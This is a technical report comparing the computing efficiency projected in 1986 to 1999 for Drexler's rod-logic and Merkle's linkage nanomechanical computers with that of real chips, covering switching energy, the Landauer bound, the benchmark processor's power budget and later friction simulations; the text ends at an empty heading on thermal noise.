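# Nanomechanical computer projections compared with the efficiency of real chips

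## Joules per operation and how logic spends them

A nanomechanical computer is a hypothetical machine that computes with moving parts the size of molecules. In the 1980s and 1990s, the engineer Eric Drexler, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle and the nanomedicine researcher Robert Freitas calculated how much computing such a machine could do per watt, per kilogram and per unit of volume. Their figures far exceeded those of any computer then on sale. Nobody has built the machine, but silicon electronics have kept improving, so we can now measure how close the AI accelerators of 2026 (chips specialised for the matrix arithmetic of AI) come to those projections. Much of the work in this comparison is making sure that the same thing is counted for both.

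Drexler argued in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that computers need not be electronic. A digital computer is a set of switches that turn one another on and off, and mechanical switches were uncompetitive only because they were big, slow and unreliable at ordinary sizes. He still expected the fastest computers to be electronic. Judging by *Report on Nanocon 1* (Cramer, 1989), a magazine column about a Seattle conference where Drexler spoke, he based his calculations on rods because quantum effects make electronic devices at that scale hard to assess, whereas an engineer can calculate the speed and power consumption of a stiff sliding rod. The mechanical figures were therefore estimates of how much computing fits into very little matter and energy, not predictions that mechanical computers would outperform electronic ones.

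### Two ways to build a NAND gate

A logic gate is the smallest unit of a computer that performs logic. It takes one or more bits, each a 0 or a 1, and produces one bit by a fixed rule. The NAND gate takes two bits and outputs 0 if both are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. Engineers often use it as a standard for comparison because NAND gates can be connected to compute any logical function.

Almost all processors use CMOS, a silicon technology that pairs two kinds of transistor. An n-type transistor conducts when the voltage on its control terminal is high, and a p-type transistor conducts when it is low. A high voltage represents 1 and a low voltage represents 0. A CMOS NAND gate has two n-type transistors in series between the output wire and ground, and two p-type transistors in parallel between the output wire and the power supply. If both inputs are high, both n-type transistors conduct and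 both p-type transistors shut off, so the output wire discharges to ground and the output is 0. If either input is low, the path to ground is broken and at least one p-type transistor connects the output wire to the supply, so the output is 1.

In Drexler's rod logic, stiff molecular rods about a nanometre wide cross at right angles, and each rod carries knobs. A rod's position determines whether its knob blocks the crossing rod's knob or lets that rod slide.

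One input rod crossing one output rod makes an inverter, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. In the example in Hackaday's *Rod Logic and Graphene* (2015), the output rod slides its full distance when the input rod is at rest, but pushing the input rod in makes their knobs collide and stops the output rod short. In a NAND gate, one output rod crosses two input rods, and the knobs are placed so that each input rod blocks the output rod at 0 and clears it at 1. A clock-driven spring pushes on the output rod, which can slide only if both inputs are at 1. The output is 0 if the rod slides and 1 if it is blocked.

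Both gates turn some energy into heat, though for different reasons. The output wire of the CMOS gate and the transistors it feeds act as a capacitor, so charge has to flow onto the wire to raise its voltage. For a capacitance C and a supply voltage V, the supply delivers CV². Half of that energy is stored on the wire, and the other half heats the transistor. When the output later drops to 0, the stored half turns to heat as well. The switching energy of a logic element, which is the energy it dissipates when it changes state once, is therefore about ½CV² for a CMOS gate. A better transistor does not avoid this loss as long as it connects the wire abruptly to a fixed voltage. Lowering the capacitance or the voltage reduces the loss, and voltage has the larger effect because it is squared.

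A rod has no such fixed energy loss. Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992), which contains the detailed design, devotes a chapter to how moving parts lose energy. They radiate sound into the surrounding structure, meet drag from the thermal vibrations of the solid, and lose heat when they flex or squeeze one another into tighter spaces. Most of the energy in the spring can return to the drive mechanism when the rod slides back. The rest is lost to friction, and slower motion generally reduces that loss per step. CMOS dissipates the signal energy each time, and this difference accounts for much of the appeal of the mechanical figures, which therefore depend on the friction estimates being right.

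### Operations per joule

Efficiency in this report means operations per joule, the number of useful operations a machine performs for each joule of energy it turns into heat. This is the same as operations per second per watt, because a watt is one joule per second. For example, a chip that performs 10^12 operations per second and draws 100 watts performs 10^10 operations per joule, so each operation uses 10^-10 joules.

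Frank, in *Introduction to Reversible Computing* (2005), bases his whole case on the identity that performance equals efficiency multiplied by power. The battery, the cooling system or the electricity bill always limits power. Once a machine runs at that limit, only better efficiency can increase its performance.

Joules per operation does not account for speed, so a very slow machine can score very well. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, thought that mechanical nanocomputers would almost certainly be slower than electronic ones of similar size, because atoms are heavier than electrons. Getting an answer quickly would then require running more of them in parallel.

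Efficiency also splits into factors:

operations per joule = 1 / (energy per switch × switches per operation)

A designer can lower the energy per operation by using less energy per switch or fewer switches per operation. The energy per switch depends on physics and manufacturing, while the number of switches depends on the chip's design and on what counts as an operation.

### Thermal energy and the cost of forgetting

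The natural unit for measuring how little energy a switch can use is kT, Boltzmann's constant multiplied by the absolute temperature. It sets the scale of the random jostling of every part of a warm object. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, kT is 4.1 × 10^-21 joules.

Thermal noise flips signals with energies close to kT, which makes them useless. The chance that noise flips a signal of energy E falls off roughly as e^(-E/kT). A chip with ten billion gates, each switching a billion times a second, has 10^19 switching events per second. With signals of 30 kT it would make about a million errors every second, and with signals of 100 kT about one every 10^17 years. Frank therefore takes 100 kT, or 4 × 10^-19 joules, as a reasonable signal energy for reliable logic. He put the smallest logic signals of 2005 at about 10^4 kT. Cooling the chip does not solve the problem, because the refrigerator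 uses energy to pump the heat out into a warm room.

This limit applies to the energy in the signal, but a machine that recovers that energy need not dissipate all of it. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing a bit must release a minimum amount of heat. This minimum, called the Landauer bound, is kT ln 2 per bit. *RENESIS* (2026), a paper on software for designing low-loss circuits, puts it at about 2.87 × 10^-21 joules at 300 kelvin.

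The mechanical memory cell that Freitas describes, a simplified version of Drexler's register, shows why erasing a bit releases heat. A ball sits in one of two positions, representing 0 or 1, with a barrier between them. To erase the bit, the mechanism first lowers the barrier, and the ball wanders over the whole space. A spring-loaded rod then pushes the ball back to the 0 side, which is equivalent to compressing a one-particle gas to half its volume. This takes about kT ln 2 of work, which leaves as heat. The barrier then rises again to hold the ball in place.

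Frank gives a general version of the argument that doesn't require balls and springs. The laws of physics never merge two distinct physical states into one, so when a machine goes from "either 0 or 1" to "certainly 0", the difference between the two possible earlier states must survive somewhere in its microscopic detail. That is an increase in entropy, and when the machine expels this entropy to surroundings at temperature T, it also releases at least kT ln 2 of heat.

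The bound is an average, and it depends on how much information the bit held. A bit that was certain to be 0 takes no energy to reset. One that was 0 nine times out of ten holds 0.47 bits of information, so resetting it takes at least about 1.3 × 10^-21 joules.

A logic operation has to dissipate this energy only if it loses information. An operation is logically reversible if its output determines its input, and irreversible otherwise. An inverter is reversible, but a NAND gate is irreversible because an output of 1 could have come from any of three input pairs. If both inputs are random and the machine overwrites them, keeping only the output, it loses about 1.2 bits and must release at least 3.4 × 10^-21 joules.

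Machines can avoid the energy loss from erasing bits by computing reversibly. According to *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (2026), Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation has a reversible version, and Tommaso Toffoli and Edward Fredkin then extended the idea to circuits. Bennett's method keeps every intermediate result, then runs the steps backwards to clear them instead of erasing them. The Fredkin gate has three inputs and three outputs. It swaps two of the bits if the third is 1, and a second pass restores the original. In *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints*, Merkle, Freitas and colleagues (2019) designed a NAND gate and a Fredkin gate out of hinged bars. Their simulations suggested very low energy use at molecular scale, but they had no working system.

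Reversibility also explains how a rod-logic gate could dissipate less energy than the Landauer bound. *Nanosystems* projects a dissipation below 10^-21 joules per gate, as quoted by Rintamaki (2024) in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*. The bound applies to erasing information, and a rod gate erases none if its input rods hold still until the output rod has slid back. The erasing happens in the registers, so the design has to dissipate the energy for it there.

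Present-day chips mostly operate far above the Landauer bound. *Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access memory* (2026) models two standard kinds of CMOS memory cell and finds that erasing a bit releases far more heat than the bound even after numerical optimisation, largely because the capacitors that hold the bit release heat as they discharge. A theoretical analysis by Yoshino and Tokura, *Thermodynamics of Computation for CMOS NAND Gate* (2023), finds that the Landauer part of a NAND gate's heat is similar for every input, while a second part depends on how far the gate starts from the state in which it settles. By contrast, *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) describes simulated magnetic switches under 100 nanometres across that reach the bound if erasure is slow.

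### Instructions, gate operations and FLOPs

So far "operation" has been a loose word, and it hides the largest trap in the comparison. Three units matter.

A gate operation is one use of one elementary logic element, such as a NAND gate.

An instruction is a single command that a processor can carry out, such as adding two whole numbers, fetching an item from memory, or jumping to another point in the program. In the 1980s and 1990s, people measured computer speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. One instruction requires a great many gate operations, because the processor has to fetch and decode the command and move the data as well as do the arithmetic.

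A FLOP is one addition or multiplication of floating-point numbers, which a computer stores in a binary version of scientific notation, as a string of significant digits and an exponent. The total number of bits used to store each number is its precision. Scientific computing traditionally uses 64 bits, while AI accelerators often use 16, 8 or even 4. A FLOP count means little without the precision, because a multiplication counts as one FLOP at any precision, but the work it takes grows roughly with the square of the number of significant digits. The standard 64-bit format has 53 significant binary digits, and the common 16-bit format has 11. A simple schoolbook multiplier made only of NAND gates needs about 30,000 gates for the 64-bit format and about 1,200 for the 16-bit format, not counting those that handle exponents and rounding.

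The gap between gates and instructions is wider still. In Drexler's benchmark design, by Freitas's figures, each gate dissipates about 1.3 × 10^-23 joules per cycle. The whole machine performs a billion operations per second on 60 nanowatts, or 6 × 10^-17 joules per operation. This is more than four million times the gate figure because the machine has a million gates, and its registers and other parts also use power. *Nanosystems* lists less than 10^-21 joules for a gate and 10^16 instructions per second per watt, or 10^-16 joules per instruction, among its headline figures. Comparing the gate figure with the energy of an instruction on a real chip would therefore overstate the mechanical advantage at least a hundred thousand times. Freitas equates a billion operations per second with about one gigaflop, a billion FLOPs per second, without specifying the floating-point precision. That may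 be adequate for a rough estimate, but a processor with no dedicated floating-point circuitry can need dozens of instructions for a single FLOP.

### Measuring a gap in orders of magnitude

Ratios this large are easier to compare in orders of magnitude. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a thousandfold gain is three orders. Lowering the supply voltage from 5 volts to 1 cuts switching energy by a factor of 25, or about 1.4 orders. When factors are multiplied, their orders of magnitude add. If each switch uses a hundredth as much energy and each operation needs a tenth as many switches, efficiency rises by two orders plus one, or three in total.

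The same scale gives a way to say what share of a projected gain has arrived:

share = log(achieved / starting point) / log(projected / starting point)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that computers start at 10^5 operations per joule, that someone projects 10^15, and that real machines later reach 10^11. On a logarithmic scale they have covered six of the ten orders of magnitude, or 60 percent, but on an ordinary scale they have reached only 0.01 percent of the target. The logarithmic scale suits a technology that advances by repeated multiplication, where going from 10^5 to 10^6 may take about as much effort as going from 10^10 to 10^11. However, it can make the gap look small, since the missing 40 percent is still a factor of ten thousand. The percentage also depends on the starting point. If the count starts at 10^3, the same machines have covered eight of twelve orders, or 67 percent.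 Any such percentage should therefore be reported with its starting year and the remaining factor.

How much of the gain that Drexler, Merkle and Freitas projected for molecular machines has silicon delivered, and how much is left?

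## What the nanocomputer estimates of 1986 to 1999 said

Between 1986 and 1999, Drexler, Merkle and Freitas published figures for a relay, a logic gate, a whole processor and a machine as complex as a brain, but no single joint forecast. Their assumptions about energy changed from one figure to the next. Only the processor, which Drexler designed in the early 1990s, is described in enough detail for us to calculate its operations per joule and compare them with those of real chips. Some of the earlier figures concern only size or speed, though they are easy to misread as claims about efficiency.

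### Small computers and a fast brain

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler distinguished bulk technology, which handles atoms in vast numbers, from molecular technology, which would place individual atoms as designed. The chips of 1986 were made with bulk technology. Their components were about a tenth the width of a fine hair, and each transistor held trillions of atoms.

The book's computer estimates assume that molecular technology exists. Drexler's argument that it is possible rests largely on biology. The ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, joins amino acids in the order specified by a strand of RNA, so at least one kind of molecular machine already builds complex molecules under program control.

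Drexler estimated that, with that degree of control, a simple mechanical computer would fit in 1/100 of a cubic micron, a cube about 215 nanometres on a side. He also estimated that the equivalent of a microprocessor would fit in 0.0003 cubic micron, a cube about 67 nanometres on a side. Diamond has about 176 atoms per cubic nanometre, so even a solid 67-nanometre cube of it would contain only about 50 million atoms, while a single transistor of the time had more than ten thousand times as many.

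The smaller volume looks reasonable compared with the later, more detailed design. Freitas reports 16 cubic nanometres per gate for rod logic, so 0.0003 cubic micron would hold almost 19,000 gates if it contained nothing else. At four transistors per NAND gate, that is equivalent to about 75,000 transistors. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300.

The most useful energy figure from 1986 is for an electrical relay that would switch at less than 0.1 volt and use under 100 electron-volts. An electron-volt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt, so 100 electron-volts is 1.6 × 10^-17 joules, or about 3,900 kT. Frank estimated the smallest logic signals of 2005 at about 10^4 kT, so silicon came within a factor of three of the relay's upper limit in less than two decades. The target was modest as stated, although "under" leaves open how much less energy the relay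 might use.

The best-known machine in the book is about the size of a coffee mug. It has the complexity of a brain, runs a million times faster than one, and draws 15 megawatts. That is a million times 15 watts, which is close to the power of a human brain, so Drexler had multiplied the brain's speed and its heat by the same factor. The machine would do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds and use about 130 kilowatt-hours, as much energy as a 15-watt brain uses in a year.

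This estimate therefore assumes no improvement on the brain's energy efficiency. Treating the millionfold speed-up as a millionfold gain in operations per joule would overstate the efficiency projected in 1986 by the same factor. The computer would need very good cooling, because a mug-sized computer of a third of a litre would release about 45 kilowatts from every cubic centimetre.

### Merkle's figure for a single gate

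The first energy figure for rod logic itself that we can date precisely is from 5 June 1989. In *Energy dissipation per gate operation of 10**-24 joules*, a post to the online discussion group sci.nanotech, Merkle (1989) put the dissipation of Drexler's design at about 10^-21 joules per "lock" operation, for rods at 300 kelvin that take 50 picoseconds to operate. A lock is the place where one rod can block another, and Merkle treated one lock operation as roughly equivalent to one gate operation.

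That is about 0.24 kT, roughly a third of the Landauer bound. The loss can be below the bound because the gate itself erases no information. Merkle noted that any device with such low losses would have to be fully reversible.

The 10^-24 joules in the posting's title is the energy that a parametric quantron would dissipate per operation at 4 kelvin, with each operation taking a nanosecond. The physicist Konstantin Likharev had proposed this reversible superconducting device in 1982. On paper, it was a thousand times better than rod logic. Merkle warned that the two estimates were not directly comparable, and said that the difference would largely disappear if both devices ran at similar speeds and temperatures.

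A rough calculation supports this. Even a perfect refrigerator needs about 74 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4 kelvin to a room at 300 kelvin. Including that work, the superconducting device uses about 7.5 × 10^-23 joules per operation, and its advantage over the rods shrinks from a thousandfold to about thirteenfold. It is also 20 times slower, taking a nanosecond per operation. If friction losses per operation fall in proportion to speed, rods slowed to match it would dissipate about 5 × 10^-23 joules, slightly less than the cooled device.

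Merkle saw no reason to think either design was optimal, and asked readers whether they knew of anything better. So the earliest rod-logic figure was already an example of what one design might do at one speed, and was not presented as a physical limit.

### The benchmark processor

Drexler (1991) covered the subject at length in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation*. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who had written the foreword to *Engines of Creation*, supervised it. *Nanosystems* followed a year later, and its processor is the most complete of all the designs.

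As Freitas describes it, the processor has a million gates, 100,000 logic rods and 10,000 registers, the cells that hold bits between steps. It also has supporting parts, including a flywheel that stores energy between strokes. It fits in a cube about 400 nanometres on a side and has a mass of about 10^-16 kilograms. It draws about 60 nanowatts and performs about 10^9 operations per second, ten times as many as a typical desktop computer of 1998.

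These numbers are reasonably consistent. A million gates at 16 cubic nanometres each and 10,000 registers at 40 cubic nanometres each take up 1.64 × 10^7 cubic nanometres. That is about a quarter of the cube's 6.4 × 10^7 cubic nanometres, which leaves the rest for the drive system and other parts. The mass implies a density of about 1,600 kilograms per cubic metre, a little under half that of diamond, which is plausible for a diamond-like machine with gaps for moving parts.

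The clock rate is also plausible on the design's own terms. Freitas describes a programmable logic array, a grid of knobbed rods that computes a set of logic functions at once through three successive rod movements. At the 0.1 nanoseconds per gate that *Nanosystems* gives, these take 0.3 nanoseconds. Signals also have to cross the machine, and Rintamaki reads the design as sending them at about 1.7 kilometres per second, a tenth of the speed of sound in diamond. At that speed, a signal crosses 400 nanometres in 0.24 nanoseconds. Both delays fit within a one-nanosecond cycle.

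Three measures of performance follow from the benchmark:

operations per joule = 10^9 per second / (6 × 10^-8 watts) ≈ 1.7 × 10^16

operations per second per cubic metre = 10^9 / (4 × 10^-7)^3 ≈ 1.6 × 10^28

operations per second per kilogram = 10^9 / 10^-16 = 10^25

The inputs are round numbers, so these results are accurate to within a factor of about two at best. The figures for volume and mass come from scaling up one tiny processor, which releases heat at about 10^12 watts per cubic metre, or 600 megawatts per kilogram. A large block of such processors would need so much coolant that it would do less computing per unit of volume or mass than these figures suggest. Operations per joule would stay about the same, apart from the power needed to pump the coolant.

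### Where the 60 nanowatts go

Freitas gives the power of the whole processor and the loss per gate, and the rest of the budget follows from arithmetic. Each gate dissipates about 0.013 zeptojoules per cycle, where a zeptojoule is 10^-21 joules. For all the gates together:

10^6 gates × 1.3 × 10^-23 joules × 10^9 cycles per second = 1.3 × 10^-8 watts, or 13 nanowatts

The registers are harder to pin down. Suppose that each one erases a full bit in every cycle, and that it does so at the Landauer bound for 300 kelvin:

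10^4 registers × 2.87 × 10^-21 joules × 10^9 cycles per second = 2.9 × 10^-8 watts, or 29 nanowatts

Together these make 42 nanowatts. The other 18 nanowatts would have to cover register losses beyond the theoretical minimum, plus the clock, the drive rods and the flywheel. This division is an estimate that assumes every register is erased each cycle. If some registers keep their contents, erasure takes less than 29 nanowatts and the other losses take more. *Nanosystems* divides the problem the same way, analyzing moving rods, blocked rods and registers separately before adding up the power requirements of a whole processor.

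Rintamaki cites a figure from the section of *Nanosystems* on moving rods that appears to conflict with this budget. It is 0.05 zeptojoules, almost four times Freitas's figure. If each gate lost that much per cycle, the gates alone would use 50 nanowatts. With the registers' 29 nanowatts and the remaining 18 unchanged, the processor would draw about 97 nanowatts instead of 60, a small difference in a comparison that spans many orders of magnitude. Most likely, the two figures measure different things. The benchmark has ten gates for every rod, so Freitas's figure amounts to 0.13 zeptojoules per rod, and 0.05 zeptojoules could be one part of the loss from a moving rod.

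The budget depends much more on how often the machine erases bits. Its million gates share 10,000 registers, so on the assumption above it erases one bit for every hundred gate operations. Freitas estimates that a conventional computer erases between 0.1 and 1 bits per gate per cycle. At that rate, the same million gates would use between 290 and 2,900 nanowatts for erasure, even if every erasure took only the minimum energy set by the Landauer bound. The processor would then need between 5 and 50 times its actual power budget.

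Rod logic avoids erasing a bit at every gate by chaining its gates in a retractile cascade. The rods move one after another until the result reaches an output register, then slide back in reverse order. During the reversible part of the computation, each gate loses about 0.003 kT per cycle, compared with about 0.7 kT if it erased a bit. This reduction of more than a hundredfold comes from the way the machine computes and has little to do with its small size.

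The loss per gate is also about 77 times lower than Merkle's figure of 1989. Merkle assumed 50 picoseconds per operation and *Nanosystems* assumes about 100, which could explain some of the difference, but only about a factor of two if losses are proportional to speed. The later figure comes from a more detailed design. The discrepancy affects the efficiency of a whole processor less than the factor of 77 suggests. Gates at Merkle's 10^-21 joules would use 1,000 nanowatts, and the processor would still perform about 10^15 operations per joule.

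### From the benchmark to the headline number

The figure of 10^16 instructions per second per watt comes from a list of capabilities at the start of *Nanosystems*. Rintamaki looked for the calculation behind it but found none set out explicitly in the book, and judged the claim plausible but vague. The benchmark seems to supply most of the missing calculation. It gives 1.7 × 10^16 operations per joule, which rounds down to 10^16 instructions per second per watt if each operation is one instruction.

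A million gates is ample for a simple processor that completes one instruction per cycle, but the 10,000 registers hold one bit each, or 1,250 bytes in total. Almost any useful program would need more memory, and *Nanosystems* treats random-access memory and mass storage separately from the processor. The 60-nanowatt figure may therefore leave out much of the energy needed to fetch instructions and data from outside the cube. For programs that constantly access a large memory, operations per joule would be lower than the headline figure.

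The same list includes a compact parallel computer that performs 10^15 MIPS, or 10^21 instructions per second. At 10^16 instructions per joule, it would draw 10^5 watts, which is the amount of heat that *Nanosystems* proposes to remove from a cubic centimetre. The computing would take a trillion benchmark processors, which would draw about 60 kilowatts and occupy only 0.064 cubic centimetres. The machine's size therefore depends more on the need for coolant than on the size of the processors.

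### Freitas's restatement in 1999

Freitas's *Nanomedicine* is about robots small enough to travel through the body, which have only picowatts of power available. Freitas therefore restated Drexler's efficiency figure as about 10^4 instructions per second per picowatt, which equals 10^10 MIPS per watt or 10^16 instructions per joule. Another chapter gives 2 × 10^4 operations per second per picowatt. The two figures differ only in rounding, and both come from Drexler's design, so their agreement adds no evidence that the design would work.

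The book also includes a scaled-down design. Freitas estimates that a primitive mechanical computer with 2,000 gates, 100 registers and a clock rate of 1,000 cycles per second would fit in a cube 33 nanometres on a side. The gates would take up 32,000 cubic nanometres and the registers 4,000. The computer would be about as complex as the 4004 and far slower than the benchmark processor, but a medical robot might need no more than that for simple control.

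Freitas reports Merkle's suggestion that nearly reversible operation, with a slower clock, could cut the energy per instruction by at least another factor of 100, giving at least 10^18 instructions per joule. If friction vanished entirely but the registers still erased the 10,000 bits per cycle assumed in the power budget, the processor would reach only about 3.5 × 10^16 operations per joule, roughly twice the benchmark. At 10^18 instructions per joule, each instruction could use no more than 10^-18 joules, enough to erase about 350 bits at the Landauer bound.

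Reaching that level would require a differently organised processor as well as slower rods. According to Freitas, a computer that used retractile cascades throughout might average fewer than 10^-4 erasures per gate per cycle. For a million gates, that is fewer than 100 bits per cycle, well within the allowance. Merkle's suggestion is therefore consistent with the physics of erasure. But nobody had worked it out as a complete processor, as Drexler had the benchmark, so it is better treated as a separate and more speculative projection.

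Freitas did not think rods were the best possible technology. Mechanical switching might be limited to about 50 picoseconds, and electronic devices could be a thousand to ten thousand times faster. Some electronic proposals also had lower projected losses. One electrostatic switch might dissipate 10^-5 kT per gate per cycle at room temperature, about 300 times less than rod logic. Mechanical designs, however, were easier for engineers to understand and model.

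### Lower bounds and forecasts

That preference for what can be modelled is central to Drexler's method. An upper bound on performance is a figure that no machine can exceed, and it usually comes from a law of physics. To establish a lower bound on what the best machine can do, an engineer needs only one design that would work. If rod logic can perform 10^16 instructions per joule, then the best computer that physics allows can perform at least that many, whatever it is made of. *Nanosystems* has an appendix on this reasoning, which Drexler calls theoretical applied science.

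On this view, leaving out electronics does no harm because it can only make the estimate too low. The best electronic nanocomputer might be better than the best mechanical one. Rintamaki, who disliked the omission, lists several other conservative choices. Drexler seldom looked for the optimal design, and he preferred false negatives, which reject a device that would have worked, to false positives, which accept one that would fail. The published numbers also contain some slack. The opening list specifies gates that dissipate less than 10^-21 joules, while the benchmark needs only about 1/77 of that.

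Drexler did not mean the figures as a forecast either. The opening list describes capabilities that "appear to be both physically possible and practically realizable", but gives no dates. A forecast would also have to cover who would pay for the machine, how they would learn to build it and whether a cheaper technology would provide the same capabilities first. By 1999 there had been little experimental work. Freitas mentions sliding mechanical logic gates about 30 microns in size, which engineers at the University of Minnesota made in 1990, and a reversible latch of about 50 nanometres, which researchers operated with the tip of an atomic force microscope in 1996. A gate in the benchmark would be about 2.5 nanometres across.

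A conservative performance estimate is a lower bound only if the design would work. Slack in a design protects against moderate errors in the quantities the designer considered, but much less against a source of friction or noise the designer left out. Later critics have argued that the rod-logic calculations have this problem. Rintamaki raises a similar worry about reliability, since Drexler assumed that faults would become apparent quickly, whereas some might build up slowly and escape notice.

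Drexler's benchmark for energy is about 10^16 instructions per joule. If his sliding-rod design would work, that bound holds regardless of what the chip industry does. Silicon's efficiency in 2026, whether above or below that figure, can't settle whether the design is practical. The benchmark is useful as a fixed point against which to measure real chips.

The table collects the estimates. A dash means that the estimate gives no such figure, or that the figure does not apply.

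| Year | Source | Machine or part | Volume | Speed | Energy or power | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Drexler | Simple mechanical computer | 0.01 cubic micron | – | – | – |
| 1986 | Drexler | Microprocessor equivalent | 0.0003 cubic micron | – | – | – |
| 1986 | Drexler | Electrical relay | – | – | Under 1.6 × 10^-17 J per switch | – |
| 1986 | Drexler | Brain-like machine | About a coffee mug | A million times a brain | 15 MW | Same as a brain |
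| 1989 | Merkle | One rod-logic lock | – | 50 picoseconds | About 10^-21 J per operation | – |
| 1992 | *Nanosystems*, as reported by Freitas | One gate in the benchmark | 16 cubic nanometres | One cycle per nanosecond | 1.3 × 10^-23 J per cycle | – |
| 1992 | *Nanosystems*, as reported by Freitas | Benchmark processor | 0.064 cubic micron | 10^9 operations per second | 60 nW | 1.7 × 10^16 |
| 1992 | *Nanosystems*, as quoted by Rintamaki | Computers in the opening list | – | Up to 10^21 instructions per second | – | 10^16 |
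| 1999 | Freitas | Restatement of the benchmark | – | About 10^9 cycles per second | 10^12 watts per cubic metre | 10^16 |
| 1999 | Merkle's suggestion, as reported by Freitas | Nearly reversible version | – | Slower clock | – | At least 10^18 |

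## Friction, thermal noise and other tests of the nanomechanical figures

The benchmark's 10^16 instructions per joule comes from calculation alone. It is reliable only if Drexler counted every large source of loss and got its size roughly right. Parts lose energy to friction where they slide or turn. They also carry kinetic energy, which becomes heat if the machine doesn't recover it each time they stop. Thermal motion can push a rod out of place, and the clock that drives the machine uses power too. Later work addresses all of these, mostly through simulations of single parts.

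### Friction in a single joint

Merkle and colleagues replaced sliding rods with hinged bars, which removes most of the sliding friction. The basic part of their design is a lock, two hinged parallelograms joined by a connecting bar. Each parallelogram stands upright for 0 and leans over for 1. When one leans, it tilts the connecting bar out of line with the other's side bars, so the other can no longer move. A second part, the balance, resembles the beam of a pan balance. The clock pushes on its centre, and only the unlocked end can move. The data determine which end is locked, and therefore which output moves.

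In a molecular version the hinges would be single chemical bonds. The friction estimate for them comes from *Evaluating the Friction of Rotary Joints in Molecular Machines* (2017), in which Hogg, Moses and Allis simulated a rotor that turns on carbon bonds inside a rigid diamond-like housing, in vacuum at 300 kelvin. Friction is so low that the rotor barely slows down during any simulation short enough to run, so they measured its jitter instead. The collisions that slow a moving part also make it jitter at rest, and the fluctuation-dissipation theorem gives the exact relation between the two, which allows the friction to be calculated from the jitter and the temperature.

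The energy lost in turning a joint through an angle φ in a time t is

energy = k × φ² / t

where k is the joint's drag coefficient. The simulated value of k was 2 × 10^-35 kilogram square metres per second. For a turn of about one radian at 100 million operations per second, Merkle and colleagues calculated a loss of 2.4 × 10^-27 joules per joint. A whole lock has several joints and would lose about ten times as much, or 2.4 × 10^-26 joules. That is less than a hundred-thousandth of kT.

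Hogg and colleagues checked the method on a carbon nanotube spinning inside a larger one, where friction is high enough to measure from both the tube's slowing and its jitter. Slowing over one nanosecond gave a damping rate of 0.40 per nanosecond, and jitter over 0.1 nanoseconds gave 0.45. The uncertainties were roughly half the measured values or more, but an error of a factor of two or three hardly matters here. The choice of joint matters much more, since the nested tubes had 120 times the friction of the bonded rotor. Even with that much friction in its joints, a lock would lose only about 3 × 10^-24 joules.

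Experiments have not yet tested these numbers. Hogg and colleagues cite a measurement of the work needed to force one crowded chemical bond to rotate, which was 5 × 10^-20 joules, or about 12 kT. A good mechanism could recover much of that work, so the measurement gives only an upper limit on the energy lost. That limit is seven orders of magnitude above the simulated friction.

The simulated rotor was also isolated. In a real lock it would be attached to long bars connecting it to more of the surrounding structure, which could raise or lower the drag. Neighbouring rotors could interfere with one another. Merkle and colleagues acknowledge both effects but did not simulate them.

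### How to get 10^21 FLOP per joule

The energy an operation loses to this kind of friction is proportional to its speed, so the energy per operation multiplied by the time per operation is constant. Merkle and colleagues put this constant at about 10^-34 joule-seconds for a logic operation that turns ten joints by a radian each. (Ten joints at the simulated drag give 2 × 10^-34, so the published figure is rounded down.) An operation that takes 10 nanoseconds uses about 10^-26 joules, and one that takes a microsecond about 10^-28. If friction were the only loss, efficiency would have no upper limit, because the machine could always run more slowly.

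Press accounts have credited such machines with about 10^21 FLOP per joule. Merkle and colleagues give no figure in FLOP, but one of that size is easy to reconstruct. At 10^-26 joules per gate operation, 10^21 FLOP per joule allows 100,000 gate operations for each FLOP. That is reasonable for the arithmetic, at about three times the number of NAND gates in a simple 64-bit multiplier.

It makes no allowance for anything else. At 10^21 FLOP per joule, each FLOP can use only 10^-21 joules, and erasing one bit at the Landauer bound takes nearly three times that. Erasing one bit releases as much heat as 120,000 lock operations. A machine with this efficiency could erase at most one bit for every three FLOPs. Merkle and colleagues drew a reversible gate but did not design a processor that erases so few bits. Without such a design, lower friction could at best double the benchmark's efficiency.

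The figure also leaves out the rest of the processor. If each instruction took a million lock operations, as in a machine the size of the benchmark, and joint friction were the only energy loss, the processor would execute about 4 × 10^19 instructions per joule.

### Stopping and restarting the parts

Merkle and colleagues calculated the effects of inertia by hand. They assumed that half the mass of a lock, or 9 × 10^-22 kilograms, oscillates 100 million times a second with an amplitude of 10 nanometres. It reaches 6.3 metres per second, and the greatest force on it is 3.6 piconewtons, more than a thousand times too weak to break a carbon-carbon bond, so the motion would not break the lock.

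By the same figures, the moving mass carries about 1.8 × 10^-20 joules of kinetic energy at top speed, or 4.3 kT, which is about 740,000 times the friction loss of the whole lock. To benefit from the low friction, the clock would have to recover all but about one part in 740,000 of this energy every time the parts stop.

Seet, Ouldridge and Doye (2022), in *Simulation of reversible molecular mechanical logic gates and circuits*, doubt that anything like this is possible. They compare the problem to a vibrating spring, whose Q factor is the ratio of the energy it stores to the energy it loses per radian of oscillation. The tiny cantilevers in atomic force microscopes reach a Q of 1,000 to 10,000 in ultra-high vacuum, at 10 to 100 megahertz. Seet and colleagues expect logic gates to have a lower Q, because engineers design cantilevers to vibrate freely, while gates are neither perfectly rigid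 nor perfectly elastic.

With a Q of 10,000, the lock would lose about 1.1 × 10^-23 joules per cycle, and with a Q of 1,000 it would lose ten times more. Both losses are far below kT, but the smaller is more than 400 times the friction estimate and close to the 1.3 × 10^-23 joules per gate in Drexler's benchmark. Links appear to have a thousandfold advantage over rods mostly because the calculations include different losses.

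A slower clock greatly reduces the loss, since kinetic energy falls with the square of speed. At 10 megahertz the loss at the same Q would be about 10^-25 joules. Merkle and colleagues suggest the clock could store and return energy, and they sketch cams to produce its four overlapping signals. But they assume the clock exists and leave its design out of the paper.

### Thermal noise in rod logic

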